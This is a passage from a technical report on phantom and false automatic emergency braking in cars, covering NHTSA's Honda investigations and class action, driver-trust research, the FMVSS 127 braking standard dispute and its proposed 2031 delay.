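For crossing objects, the false-alarm rate of 1.12% is much more reliable, because it is based on more than 70,000 harmless trials. The system missed 24.2% of the preventable collisions, many of them because it treats an object's track as stable after three scans and then stops applying the condition based on position alone. From then on it requires evidence of urgency, which a pedestrian 0.4 metres wide provides only when the gap is already small. In another 93,840 trials, even the ideal system could not have prevented the collision,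 because the object entered the path too late.

Even the 75.8% success rate counts braking commands, not avoided collisions. When the rule braked for a crossing object, it did so on average 0.35 seconds before the impact would otherwise have occurred, and about 0.05 seconds before full braking had to begin. Because the simulated brakes did not respond for the first 0.2 seconds, some of the encounters counted as successes would still have ended in contact, at a lower speed.

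## Honda's inadvertent braking and what false alarms do to drivers

Researchers can count every unnecessary activation in a simulation because they know in each trial whether a collision would have followed. Nobody keeps that count on public roads, so NHTSA has to rely largely on complaints, including about 1,400 from Honda owners that their cars braked for no reason.

### The investigations

Honda sells its AEB as the Collision Mitigation Braking System. On 21 February 2022 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of it, the first stage of a defect investigation. The evaluation covered CR-Vs from model years 2017 to 2019 and Accords from 2018 and 2019, an estimated 1,732,000 cars in total. *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2022), the NHTSA notice that opened the case, reports 278 complaints, 171 about the CR-V and 107 about the Accord. Drivers described the car braking at random and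 without warning, with nothing in its path. Some said the car had lost a lot of speed, and six alleged a collision with minor injuries.

NHTSA began a separate evaluation on 7 March 2024, after 46 complaints about two other models, the Insight and the Passport. The evaluation covered an estimated 250,712 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024).

The following month NHTSA upgraded the CR-V and Accord case to an engineering analysis and added the 2020 to 2022 model years, which brought the total to about 3 million cars. Sophia and Shah reported for Reuters that the agency must carry out this analysis before it can demand a recall.

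By April 2024, consumers had sent NHTSA 1,294 complaints, of which 31 alleged a crash and 50 an injury. The agency then added reports from Honda and other sources and counted each car only once, which gave 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that "may relate to the alleged defect". Sophia and Shah gave the number of consumer complaints as 2,876, but that is almost certainly the total from all sources. If so, NHTSA learned of more than half of the affected cars only through Honda's own records. Injuries outnumber crashes in both sets of figures, so at least some people blamed an injury on the braking alone.

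In January 2025 NHTSA also upgraded the Insight and Passport case and added the 2023 Passport, for a total of 295,125 cars. By then it had 106 consumer complaints and 412 reports from Honda, covering 475 different cars after it removed duplicates. Three complaints alleged a crash. *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) lists three injury incidents in its table but two in its text.

In both cases, Honda told NHTSA that some customers "possibly had an inadequate understanding" of the system and its limits. But many owners said their dealer could not reproduce the braking or had told them it was normal.

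Honda may be partly right, because an owner who complains of phantom braking may have experienced a nuisance activation. That explanation does not fit well with reports from drivers who saw an empty road. A dealer's failure to reproduce the event is weak evidence either way. If a car brakes falsely once every 5,000 km, a mechanic on a 10 km test drive has a one in 500 chance of seeing it happen. A dealer who calls the braking normal accepts that it happened but does not explain the cause.

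Neither case appears to have led to a recall. *Honda Engineering Analysis EA25002* (2025), an entry on a consumer website, lists the Insight and Passport case as pending, with no recall.

### The class action

Owners had sued Honda in a federal court in California in 2018. Their case originally covered several driver-assistance functions, but by the trial it concerned only automatic braking in 2017 to 2019 CR-Vs and 2018 to 2020 Accords. Varona (2026), in *Honda System Not 'Perfect,' But Also Not Defective, Jury Told*, reported the closing arguments of 27 March 2026. The class of more than 100,000 drivers claimed that the system caused dangerously abrupt stops. Honda's lawyer argued that the system was not perfect but was not defective by industry standards.

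The verdict came four days later and mostly favored Honda. According to Daily Journal's *Jury delivers partial verdict for Honda in braking defect class action* (2026), the jurors found that the California and New York classes had failed to prove a breach of contract, but could not agree on a claim under California's consumer protection law.

The jurors had to decide whether Honda had broken its obligations to buyers. They could answer no while believing every driver who testified, so the verdict does not settle the engineering question. NHTSA is considering whether the cars pose an unreasonable risk to safety, and the verdict does not bind it.

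### What is public about the system

Honda's system combines a radar and a camera. According to Sophia and Shah, it first gives the driver visual and audible alerts, then brakes hard if a crash becomes unavoidable. Honda's owner's manuals list conditions in which the system may not work properly.

The public record contains little else of use to an engineer. It omits the system's braking thresholds and how it combines the two sensors, for example whether radar and camera must both detect an object before the car brakes hard. Manufacturers have to send NHTSA the field reports they receive from dealers and others, but the agency keeps these confidential. Honda's perception stage probably has a learned part and its decision stage is probably rule-based, though this is a guess from general practice in cars of that age. It is not possible to tell from this case which stage was at fault.

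Many drivers who complained said the car braked without warning, although the system should sound an alert first. This is more typical of a ghost object, an error in the perception stage, than of an oversensitive threshold. If a threshold were too sensitive, the car would approach a real object, sound the alert too early and then brake too early. An object that suddenly appears in the track list 10 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h already has a time to collision of 0.72 seconds, so it crosses the warning and braking thresholds almost together. But a driver startled by hard braking may also forget hearing an alert a moment earlier.

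In a separate lawsuit, *Jones et al. v. American Honda Motor Co., Inc*, owners of other Honda models (Odysseys, Civics, HR-Vs, Claritys and Pilots from 2018 to 2025) allege that a defect in the front camera affects collision warning, automatic braking and the lane functions. If they are right, a single faulty sensor can disturb several functions at once, and a driver would have even more trouble working out which of them had acted.

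### Reports per thousand cars

The rates below are the number of reports divided by the number of cars. The last column includes reports from Honda and other sources and counts each car once.

| Investigation | Cars | Consumer complaints | Complaints per 1,000 cars | Cars in all reports, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CR-V and Accord, February 2022 | 1,732,000 | 278 | 0.16 | not yet counted |
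| Insight and Passport, March 2024 | 250,712 | 46 | 0.18 | not yet counted |
| CR-V and Accord, April 2024 | about 3,000,000 | 1,294 | 0.43 | 0.96 |
| Insight and Passport, January 2025 | 295,125 | 106 | 0.36 | 1.61 |

These figures are not rates of false activation, because the table has neither a count of events nor a measure of exposure, such as distance driven. Each car appears once in the last column, whether it brakes for the same bridge every morning or has done so once in five years. NHTSA noted that some cars had several reports of recurring failures.

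The number of drivers who report is also a poor guide to the number affected. Most drivers who have a fright do not report it to a federal agency, and some who do will have experienced a nuisance activation, or cruise control that slowed for a car in the next lane. Complaints per thousand CR-Vs and Accords rose 2.7-fold between the two notices, but in those two years the older cars covered more distance, newer cars joined the investigation and the press covered NHTSA's inquiry. The figures cannot separate the effects of these changes from those of a system that was getting worse.

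The number of complaints doesn't establish how often the cars braked without cause. If the 3 million cars had each covered 72,000 km by April 2024 (assuming four years at 18,000 km a year), they had driven 216 billion km in total, and reports on 2,876 cars amount to roughly one for every 75 million km. That would be the true rate of false activations if every driver who had one reported it, and the system would have performed very well. But if the true rate was one per 500,000 km, there were 432,000 false activations and only about one in 150 led to a report.

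The reports do not allow a fair comparison between models either. Insights and Passports have more reports per thousand cars than CR-Vs and Accords, but fewer consumer complaints per thousand. The reports Honda supplied account for the difference, which may reflect how Honda searched its records.

The number of alleged crashes does help show whether the system did more harm than good. *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response* (Lees and Lee, 2007) puts American collisions in 2005 at over six million, about 22% of them rear-end. With roughly 240 million vehicles on the road, that is about 5.5 rear-end collisions a year per thousand vehicles. At that rate, 3 million cars without AEB would run into the back of another vehicle about 66,000 times in four years. If AEB halves such crashes, as the best-known estimates suggest, it prevented about 33,000. The true number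 of crashes caused by inadvertent braking would have to be about 700 times the 47 in NHTSA's file to cancel that benefit.

The assumptions are crude, but the gap is so wide that more accurate ones would probably not close it. The gap supports Honda's argument to the jury that an imperfect system can still prevent crashes. It does not justify the false activations, since a better system could prevent the same crashes with fewer of them.

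### Which unwanted alarms cost trust

A false activation can also teach the driver to distrust the system, a harm that does not appear in crash reports. Well before AEB was common, Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) argued in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that collisions are so rare that even a good detector's alarms will mostly be false. They added that experience with other technologies had confirmed that drivers dislike false warnings. A designer cannot predict from the base rate alone how drivers will respond to repeated false alarms.

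Lees and Lee compared two kinds of unwanted alarm in a driving simulator with 64 people aged 20 to 35. An "unnecessary" alarm, which is close to a nuisance activation, sounds when the system's algorithm classifies a situation as hazardous but the driver does not see it that way, for example when a car ahead is parking. The driver can see what set it off. A "false" alarm, as they use the term, sounds at random, and the driver cannot connect it with anything on the road.

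The study had four groups of 16 drivers. One group had a warning system that was always right, one had a system prone to unnecessary alarms, one had a system prone to false alarms, and one had no system. Half of each group also did a touch-screen task while driving. Everyone drove on a four-lane town road with a 35 mph (56 km/h) limit and met the same 17 events. Twelve were harmless, and the other five required the driver to act to avoid a collision. Each faulty system sounded 17 alarms, only five of them (29%) for a real threat.

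Although the two faulty systems were equally unreliable, false alarms lowered drivers' trust and made them less willing to respond to later alarms, while unnecessary alarms increased both trust and willingness to respond. Lees and Lee explain this by dividing trust into performance (whether the system is useful), process (whether the driver can predict what it does) and purpose (whether it does what its designers intended). Both kinds of alarm are useless when they sound, but drivers can learn how the system works only from the unnecessary ones.

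The experiment had only eight drivers for each combination of system and distraction, and their average age was 23. The alarms were sounds, and a needless sound is much easier to forgive than a car that stops by itself on a motorway. The alarms were also far more frequent than in real driving. Lees and Lee cite a road trial in which 66 drivers covered 49,000 miles with a collision warning system and received about one warning, and 0.45 false warnings, per 100 miles. That is about three false alarms per driver over some 740 miles, whereas the simulator drivers got 12 unwanted alarms in one session. For these reasons, the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

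Still, the result fits the Honda complaints. Drivers who said that the car braked at random, with nothing ahead, were describing the kind of alarm that, in the simulator, reduced trust. A dealer who explained what had triggered the braking would help them predict it, even with no change to the software. Simply telling them that the braking is normal would not help them do this.

The distinction also matters for the choice between rules and learning, though only by inference. A driver can learn when a simple TTC rule tends to brake unnecessarily, such as when the car ahead slows to turn off. A learned controller should make fewer of these mistakes because it can use more of the scene, but the remaining ones may follow no pattern the driver can recognise. Lees and Lee also describe "incomprehensible" alarms, which are correct warnings that make no sense to the driver, who may then ignore them.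 A learned controller could easily produce these by braking early in response to a subtle pattern of movement. It might brake falsely less often than a rule but lose more of the driver's trust each time. The simulator study did not test this, because Lees and Lee scripted both of the faulty systems.

### Slower reactions and over-reliance

A driver may distrust a system and still react to it promptly. The evidence that distrust slows people's reactions comes mostly from studies of warnings. In *Alarm mistrust in automobiles*, Bliss and Acton (2003) measured how participants drove and reacted to collision alarms of varying reliability, with 70 participants in the first experiment. Lees and Lee cite this among several studies that link frequent false alarms with distrust, abrupt and unwarranted responses, and more driving errors.

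Frequent false alarms can lead people to ignore alerts, which aviation researchers call the cry-wolf effect. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* cites a 1985 analysis by Sorkin and Woods showing that a person and an automatic detector together may do better than the person alone only while the false-alarm rate is fairly low. At higher rates, the person spends attention checking alarms or stops heeding them.

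Experiments on false alarms have had mixed results. Maltz and Shinar, in *Imperfect in-vehicle collision avoidance warning systems can aid distracted drivers*, put 43 people in a simulator with an imperfect warning system and a second task that took their eyes and attention. With the less reliable system, the distracted drivers left a longer, safer gap to the car in front. With the more reliable system, they relied on it too much and followed more closely. Drivers may therefore take more risks with a system that hardly ever errs than with one that errs now and then. The study was small, and a driver in a simulator cannot get hurt, so it is a poor reason to tolerate false alarms, but it does suggest that eliminating them would not bring a proportional benefit.

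These findings apply only partly to emergency braking, because AEB brakes even if the driver ignores the warning. The warning typically comes only about a second before the braking, so a driver who needs 1.2 seconds to react has not yet touched the pedal when AEB starts. At moderate speeds, it therefore hardly matters if distrust delays the driver by another half a second. The delay matters more at high speed. AEB alone could not stop any of AAA's cars in time from 89 km/h, and a driver who braked at the first alert would have had a much better chance of stopping.

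Distrust could do more damage if it leads drivers to floor the accelerator, which can cancel the braking. Someone whose car has braked for nothing several times may come to do this by reflex, even when there is a pedestrian ahead. Simulator studies of warning sounds cannot measure that risk, because the sounds do not take control of the car.

### Switching the system off

Drivers annoyed by false alarms can usually turn AEB off. During the trial, Honda pointed out that its owners could do so by pressing a button. Drivers who turn it off lose all its protection, so a system that brakes too readily can prevent fewer crashes across the fleet, even though it prevents more in each car where it stays on.

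Suppose a system prevents 50% of rear-end crashes when it is on, and 7% of owners switch it off. Across all cars, it prevents 46.5%. If the manufacturer makes it brake earlier, so that it prevents 54%, but the additional false alarms double the share of owners who switch it off to 14%, the total is almost unchanged at 46.4%, and the owners who leave it on get more unwanted braking.

The few direct observations suggest that not many drivers turn front crash prevention off. In 2016 IIHS researchers reported on 184 Hondas they had checked at dealers' service departments. Forward collision warning was on in all but one, while lane departure warning was on in only about a third. A year later, in a larger check of several makes, they found front crash prevention on in about 93% of cars. The comparison with lane warnings is useful because the same drivers could turn off either function. Lane warnings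 sound far more often, frequently when the driver has drifted on purpose, and many owners had evidently turned them off.

These counts provide little evidence about the owners in NHTSA's file. The Hondas that IIHS checked in 2016 were older than the cars under investigation, and most had a warning without automatic braking. An average over all owners also hides a small group with a bad experience. If one owner in a thousand had a serious false activation and every one of them switched the system off, the share of cars with AEB on would fall by a tenth of a percentage point, too little for such a check to detect. So the 93% is good evidence that false alarms have not led most owners to switch their systems off, but it is no evidence about what people do after their car has suddenly stopped on a motorway.

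*Drivers in France take legal action over ‘phantom braking’* (Topalidou, 2026) reports on one owner who switches automatic braking off at the start of every trip. The owner has to repeat this because the UN regulation requires the system to come back on each time the driver starts the car. The rule keeps AEB on for people who would otherwise turn it off once and forget about it, but it inconveniences drivers who have decided against it.

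### The car behind

A car that brakes falsely can be hit from behind the first time it happens, however much its driver trusts the system, and the person at risk may be in another vehicle. NHTSA gave rear-end collisions as the main hazard when it opened the first Honda case.

The danger of inadvertent braking depends mostly on how long the braking lasts. For example, two cars are travelling at 100 km/h, one second (28 metres) apart, and the rear driver needs 1.5 seconds to react. If the front car brakes at 8 m/s² for one second and then releases, it slows to 71 km/h. The rear driver brakes equally hard, and the gap shrinks to about 16 metres. If the front car brakes until it stops, the rear car hits it after about three seconds at a relative speed of 43 km/h. With a two-second gap, the cars don't collide in either case, and about 14 metres remain after a full stop.

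A false track that vanishes after a fraction of a second mostly just startles the driver, but one that persists can cause a crash. Waiting for confirmation before braking removes only the brief ones. It would help more to keep checking after braking begins and release the brakes once the evidence weakens. But a system that releases the brakes too readily would fail in real emergencies, where the sensors may briefly lose the target.

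French drivers have reported cars braking to a full stop. In *Rupture d'égalité relatif au mode de preuve des freinages fantômes*, a written question to the French government from July 2025, Daubié described a car on the A40 motorway that went from 130 km/h to a standstill within seconds that April and was struck from behind. In *‘120km/h to zero in seconds’*, published by The Connexion, an English-language newspaper in France, a driver named Peyrache described what appears to be the same crash. Peyrache said the day was clear, no cars were ahead or alongside, and the car lost its speed over three seconds. Nobody was seriously injured. Police asked for a technical appraisal, but the prosecutor's office declined, and the insurer of the car behind had to pay.

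That outcome shows why such crashes are hard to find in official records. The law normally blames the driver who runs into the back of another car, so the crash goes on file as an ordinary rear-end collision. The false activation doesn't appear there unless someone extracts the braking data from the car in front. Daubié complained that owners cannot do this themselves, because manufacturers make the data readable only with their own tools and usually release it only to a court-appointed expert. He said manufacturers mostly answer that the car worked normally or that the case was isolated, which is close to what dealers told Honda owners.

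Peyrache appealed for other accounts and received more than 600. The transport ministry responded with an inquiry by its vehicle market surveillance service, which is to question manufacturers and run road tests to find out whether the faults are systematic. According to J2R Auto's *Freinage "fantôme"*, the technical investigations began in August 2025 and cover software faults, badly calibrated sensors and weather that disturbs the signals. The ministry later put a questionnaire online to collect the make, model and year of the car, the circumstances, and any checks already made, such as recalibrating the sensors.

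The questionnaire should give better descriptions than a bare complaint, but it has the same weakness as NHTSA's file. Only people who believe their car braked for nothing will fill it in, and the ministry will still not know how far the other cars drove without incident. A few days of road tests will probably miss a fault that occurs once in tens of thousands of kilometres. Reading the stored data from cars whose owners have reported an event would avoid both problems, at least for finding causes.

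Caradisiac's *Freinage fantôme* reported on 30 June 2026 that eleven French drivers had filed a group action over phantom braking with the court in Aix-en-Provence. According to The Connexion's *French driving updates* (2026), one driver said that a Ford Focus had stopped abruptly on a motorway at around 100 km/h, and another that a Dacia Sandero had braked repeatedly before coming to a stop. Manufacturers have disputed that there is a widespread defect. Eleven drivers cannot prove that there is one, and neither can the roughly 3,000 members of a Facebook group on the subject, because nobody knows how many of them had a false activation or how many people who had one never joined. But a court can order an expert to examine the cars, which no owner has been able to do alone.

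## The US braking standard and the dispute over false activations

When NHTSA adopted Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 in May 2024, it was already investigating more than three million Hondas for braking without cause. The standard requires new cars to brake earlier or harder than most did at the time, and manufacturers argue that this will cause more false activations. Congress had ordered a rule in the 2021 infrastructure law. Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* explains that the law required minimum performance standards and an effective date, but NHTSA chose the speeds and the tests. NHTSA estimates that the standard will save at least 362 lives and prevent or lessen 24,321 injuries a year.

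### What a car must do

The standard covers new cars and light trucks up to 4,536 kg (10,000 pounds). It requires certain results in track tests but lets the manufacturer choose the sensors, how hard to brake and when to brake. A car can pass with a hand-written time-to-collision (TTC) rule, a neural network or a mixture.

The car must warn the driver and then avoid touching the target. The table gives the test speeds in km/h from the eCFR.

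| Target | Driver does not brake | Driver brakes too gently | Also tested in the dark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary car | 10–80 | 70–100 | No |
| Car moving at 20 km/h | 40–80 | 70–100 | No |
| Car ahead that brakes at 0.3–0.5 g | 50 or 80 | 50 or 80 | No |
| Adult crossing from the right | 10–60 | – | Yes |
| Adult crossing quickly from the left | 10–60 | – | No |
| Child stepping out from behind parked cars | 10–50 | – | No |
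| Adult standing in the lane | 10–55 | – | Yes |
| Adult walking along the lane | 10–65 | – | Yes |

In the column where the driver brakes, a robot presses the pedal about one second after the warning, hard enough to slow the car at 0.4 g, and AEB has to add the rest of the braking. The dark tests are run at 0.2 lux or less, about the brightness of moonlight, once with low beams and once with high beams. NHTSA included them because 77% of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark.

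NHTSA can pick any speed within a range, and the car has to pass every run. In the hardest test with a braking lead car, both vehicles travel at 80 km/h, 12 metres apart. If the lead car immediately braked at 0.5 g, the car behind would have about 1.5 seconds to start braking at 9 m/s², or 1.2 seconds if its brakes took 0.3 seconds to respond.

AEB must also operate at any speed from 10 to 145 km/h (90 mph) when a collision with a vehicle ahead is imminent, and up to 73 km/h for pedestrians. No track test covers speeds above 100 km/h. Stopping from 145 km/h would require braking 2.24 seconds before impact, but the standard does not require a full stop at that speed, so a car that brakes later and hits the vehicle ahead at a reduced speed can still comply. NHTSA declined the manufacturers' request to define "imminent".

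### The steel plate and the gap

Two further tests check that the car does not brake when it shouldn't. Both take place in daylight at 80 km/h.

In one false-activation test, the car drives over a steel plate, 2.4 by 3.7 metres and 25 mm thick, like those road crews lay over trenches. Metal reflects radar strongly, and a radar that measures height poorly can mistake a flat plate for a stationary car. In the other test, the car drives between two stationary cars whose nearest front wheels are 4.5 metres apart. A car 1.9 metres wide has about 1.3 metres to spare on each side, so the system has to predict the car's path accurately enough to determine that it will miss both.

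The car fails if automatic braking adds 0.25 g or more of deceleration to what the driver's braking produces. In some runs the driver does not brake, and in others a robot starts braking 1.1 seconds before the car reaches the plate or the gap. The robot runs test whether the system overreacts when a driver slows gently for something harmless.

A false warning does not count as a failure, although false warnings reduced trust in the simulator study by Lees and Lee. Mild braking does not count either, so a car that slowed at 0.24 g for three seconds before the plate would lose about 25 km/h and still pass.

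The false-activation tests are still useful because they rule out the easiest way to pass the collision tests, which is to make the system brake for any strong stationary reflection. Such a system would stop for the dummy car, but it would also brake for the plate.

### The industry's argument

The carmakers' trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, supports AEB but opposes this version of the requirement. Auto Innovators' *Automatic Emergency Braking*, a briefing from the association, predicts that at higher speeds cars will brake much sooner than drivers expect, which will irritate them and cause more rear-end crashes. With numbers from the braking and steering limits derived earlier, the argument runs:

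1. To avoid contact from 100 km/h (62 mph), a car must start braking about 1.5 seconds before impact.
2. Drivers who are in control often steer around an obstacle later than that.
3. The system cannot tell those drivers from inattentive ones.

It follows that a compliant car will sometimes brake for drivers who are in control.

The claim about 100 km/h needs correcting, because above 80 km/h the standard tests only cars whose driver is already braking. A manufacturer can pass at 100 km/h by sounding the warning about 2.8 seconds before impact and braking hard only after the driver presses the pedal. Drivers would get earlier warnings, some of them unwelcome, but the car would not have to brake hard for a driver who is about to pull out. The conflict arises at 80 km/h, where the car must stop without the driver braking. At 9 m/s² the braking limit is 1.23 seconds, or 1.53 seconds with a brake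 delay of 0.3 seconds. The industry's figure is therefore about right for 80 km/h, but not for 100 km/h.

At any speed, a driver can avoid a collision by swerving hard until about 0.72 seconds before impact, or by steering comfortably until about 1.10 seconds before. A compliant car at 80 km/h therefore has to brake up to 0.4 seconds, or some ten metres, before an attentive driver would need to start a comfortable lane change. Probably few people drive that close to a stationary car before steering, but more will do so behind a slow car that is turning off. NHTSA gives no figure for how many drivers do this in its account of the petitions against the rule.

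Toyota argued that engineers can allow for curves and parked cars but cannot predict what the driver ahead will do. Volkswagen made a similar point about pedestrians, who may change course to avoid the car. Both objections hold for a rule that assumes everyone keeps moving as they are now, but less clearly for a controller that has learned from thousands of recorded encounters how people move before they turn or stop. The industry's conclusion depends on the assumption that earlier braking must bring more false and nuisance activations. That is true when engineers move the threshold of an existing system, but it may not be if they improve the measurements or the decision boundary.

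Variation between runs strengthens the industry's case. The Alliance pointed out that in NHTSA's own tests of three vehicles, the TTC at which the brakes came on varied by at least 0.15 seconds. At 80 km/h, a car that brakes 0.15 seconds too late hits the target at 28 km/h. Because a single contact is a failure, engineers have to set the trigger earlier to allow for this variation, which reduces the driver's time to steer by the same amount. The Alliance asked for several attempts per test, for example by requiring five passes out of seven.

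Toyota and Volkswagen asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to 10 km/h instead, partly to reduce false activations. This would achieve very little, because a car braking at 9 m/s² travels only 43 centimetres as it slows from 10 km/h to a stop. A car at 80 km/h covers that distance in 0.02 seconds, so the brakes would have to come on at almost the same moment as before. The allowance would spare manufacturers some narrow failures, such as those of the new Jeep that hit AAA's dummy car at 8 km/h or less, but a driver would not notice the difference.

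### NHTSA's reply

NHTSA rejected these arguments in a November notice (Federal Register, 2024). It called the petitioners' statements "largely speculative" because they had no data on how much false activations would increase. NHTSA knew of no source of such data either, so its cost-benefit analysis assumed that the rate would stay the same as in existing cars. It conceded that a higher rate would reduce the benefits, but it estimated the benefits at 17 to 21 times the costs and thought extra rear-end crashes were unlikely to reverse the result.

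The ratio compares the standard with having no standard, whereas the Alliance preferred a milder one. If most of the benefit came from requiring cars to stop from 60 km/h, and most of the false activations from requiring them to stop from 80 km/h, the overall ratio would still look excellent, even though extending the requirement from 60 to 80 km/h might be a mistake. Nobody has published figures that would settle this.

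NHTSA had better evidence that carmakers could meet the collision tests. In its 2023 tests, one car avoided contact in every scenario except three of the five with a braking car ahead, where it hit the target at about 5 km/h or less. The car cost less than the market average, and its makers had not designed it for the standard. NHTSA also cited IIHS tests at 70 km/h, in which the share of vehicles that avoided the target in every run rose from 10% for model year 2023 to 56% for 2024. The Alliance answered that fewer than half of the vehicles NHTSA tested passed every run at 64 km/h, and that no vehicle passed every run with a pedestrian at 65 km/h in the dark.

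These results don't measure false activations. One check would be to compare how often unwanted braking occurs in cars that nearly pass and in cars that fail badly. If the better performers brake needlessly no more often, the industry's argument is much weaker.

NHTSA noted that a manufacturer may suppress or release the brakes after a substantial steering input. This helps a driver who has already begun to swerve, but not one who plans to swerve half a second later, because the car will already have started braking.

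The Alliance also submitted a simulation of the test with the child behind parked cars, in which a compliant car has to respond within 0.35 seconds. It argued that no driver behind could react that fast, so a rear-end crash was likely. NHTSA replied that a driver who keeps the legally required distance would not hit the car in front, and that braking for a real child prevents a worse collision. This reply is sound for real emergencies, but for false activations it depends on how far apart people drive. If two cars are one second apart on a motorway, a full unexpected stop ends in a crash.

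NHTSA resisted the low-speed contact allowance mainly to protect pedestrians. It calculated that allowing contact would add 2,192 minor injuries, 31 moderate injuries, three serious injuries and one death a year. It valued this harm at $179.1 million, or 4.9% of the rule's benefits for pedestrians.

### Whether two track tests can find the problem

NHTSA accepted that its two false-activation tests were not comprehensive and said it would deal with other cases through defect investigations and recalls. It argued that investigating a particular car suits such a varied problem better than a fixed test does. NHTSA cited a 2021 recall by Tesla, but the first Honda investigation has apparently led to no recall in more than four years. Recalls also begin only after drivers have experienced the fault.

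The tests can catch a system that reliably mistakes a plate for a car, or one that misjudges its own path. The gap test might expose a design like the camera rule in GatedVLA, which braked for cars parked along the kerb. If NHTSA repeats the tests, they can also catch an intermittent fault. A car that brakes for one plate in five has an 80% chance of passing a single run, but only an 11% chance of passing ten in a row.

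The two tests are much weaker checks on the cases that drivers complain about and that the industry predicts. The test road is straight and dry. Nothing may stand within 7.4 metres of the car's path apart from the test objects, and the car may not pass under a bridge, sign or gantry. Testers also avoid driving into a low sun. These conditions make the results repeatable but remove many of the things that could confuse a camera or radar. Nothing moves in either test except the car itself, so a car that brakes unnecessarily for vehicles turning off or pedestrians stopping at the kerb could still pass.

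The two false-activation tests are also easier to prepare for than the collision tests. NHTSA draws collision speeds from a wide range, but its false-activation tests always use the same plate, the same gap and the same speed of 80 km/h. An engineer could write a filter that ignores flat metal objects of about that size, or add a few thousand images of such plates to a detector's training data. A car with either change would pass, but that would be little evidence of how it responds to a metal bridge joint. An engineer can read the filter's code to see which objects it excludes, but has to test the trained detector on other objects to find out which ones it ignores.

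Even a much longer list of test scenes could not establish how often a car brakes falsely in ordinary use, because rare errors show up only over enormous distances. NHTSA would need records from cars on the road. As an alternative to the two track tests, it asked for comments on requiring cars to store data whenever AEB cut the speed by more than 20 km/h. NHTSA (2024) lists IIHS and the federal crash investigators at the NTSB among the supporters. The opponents included Honda, Volkswagen, Hyundai, Mitsubishi, the supplier Bosch and the Alliance. Honda, whose cars NHTSA was then investigating for inadvertent braking, said it was unclear what problem the requirement would address. Volkswagen made the better objection that deciding whether an activation was justified usually requires camera images, which most current cars have no room to store.

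NHTSA dropped the idea and said it might reconsider it in a wider review of crash recorders. Six months later, it faulted the industry for offering no data on false activations. The criticism was fair, but the industry had opposed collecting the data and NHTSA had decided not to require it.

False activations will matter more under the standard because it forbids a control that simply turns AEB off, except in police vehicles. AEB may still switch off in certain modes, such as towing. Owners will no longer be able to disable their protection after a few needless stops, but those with a faulty system will also be unable to turn it off while they wait for a repair.

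### The European approach

Auto Innovators wanted NHTSA to adopt the European standard, which it says offers similar safety at about one-sixth of the cost. That standard requires much less braking. The United Nations regulation, as written in 2020, requires a car to avoid a stationary one from about 40 km/h, but from 60 km/h it permits an impact at up to 35 km/h. Braking at 9 m/s² from 60 km/h, a car must start 0.61 seconds before the projected impact to meet that limit and 0.93 seconds before it to stop completely, ignoring brake delay. At 0.61 seconds it is too late to swerve, so the European limit largely avoids the conflict over steering, but it allows some crashes.

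The United Nations regulation also handles false activations differently, requiring the manufacturer to explain to the approval authority how its system avoids them and to supply evidence, which may come from simulation or road driving. The amended regulation lists scenes to cover, including turning at a junction, a car ahead that turns off, and a bend lined with guard rails. These are closer to what drivers meet than a plate on an empty track. The weakness is that the manufacturer produces the evidence, so the result depends on how closely the authority checks it. An audit of this kind would fit American law poorly, because manufacturers there certify their own cars and need no approval before sale.

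China's new mandatory standard for light vehicles, GB 39901-2025, also contains false-reaction tests. Euro NCAP, the European consumer programme, publishes ratings but cannot keep a car off the market.

### From the lawsuit to the 2031 proposal

The November 2024 notice changed little. NHTSA clarified the warning signals and corrected the layout of the test with the hidden child, which had been harder than intended for very narrow vehicles. It also deleted the word "imminent" from the vehicle test requirement to make clear that the timing of braking is not a test criterion. It rejected requests to allow low-speed contact, repeated attempts and an off switch. In January 2025 NHTSA postponed the amendments' effective date.

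By then, the Alliance had filed a petition for review, which reached a federal appeals court on 17 January (Auto Innovators, 2025). The standard remained law, and in August 2026 the online federal code still gave September 2029 as the deadline.

On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed to move that deadline to September 2031, and to September 2032 for small manufacturers. In *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, NHTSA administrator Jonathan Morrison attributes the delay to technology that "has not progressed as much as expected". Preliminary tests of 2025 models showed that current systems struggle to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light. Two years earlier, NHTSA had concluded from its test results that manufacturers could comply by 2029.

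The preliminary tests support a delay on feasibility grounds, the Alliance's other complaint. They concern missed activations, so they don't settle the dispute over false ones. NHTSA is now asking the public and the industry for data on false-positive braking and the risks of unexpected braking, with 60 days to comment after publication. The proposal would also clarify the speed tolerances in the tests and add a procedure for checking that a car detects its own AEB faults. The proposal's stated purpose is the delay, but NHTSA is also inviting comment on whether the core of the rule is practicable, so the requirements themselves could change.

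Safety groups objected the same day. In *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule*, Chase (2026) called the delay unnecessary and warned against weakening the rule. Speaking for Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance of consumer groups and insurers, Chase argued that manufacturers already had more than five years to comply and that 90% of new cars have some form of AEB. Meanwhile, the transport department is speeding up the deployment of driverless cars, which also depend on automatic braking.

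The 90% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the industry pledge that IIHS helped to broker counted systems that only slow the car before impact. The comparison with driverless cars is also imperfect, since a driverless car has no human driver whose plans it could misread. The argument that delay would lead to more deaths is stronger. Once every car on the road complies, the number of lives saved each year roughly equals the number one model year saves over its lifetime. Delaying the standard by two model years could therefore lead to up to about 720 more deaths, spread over the decades those cars are in use. The true figure should be lower, because many cars will improve without a deadline, as they did between 2023 and 2024.

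Manufacturers could produce the missing data well before 2031. They could run compliant braking settings in customers' cars without applying the brakes, as Li Auto did with its learned controller, and count how often the cars would have braked in situations where the driver then steered away.

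## Learned perception in the Tempe crash and in Tesla's phantom braking

The dispute over Standard 127 is mostly about when a car should brake for an object it has detected correctly. Many braking errors start earlier, in perception, where trained models have already replaced hand-written rules in most new cars. In 2018, an automated test car in Tempe, Arizona, failed to brake for a woman its sensors had been tracking for more than five seconds. From 2021, Tesla drivers reported that their cars slowed sharply on fast roads with nothing ahead.

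### Vehicle, bicycle or unknown object

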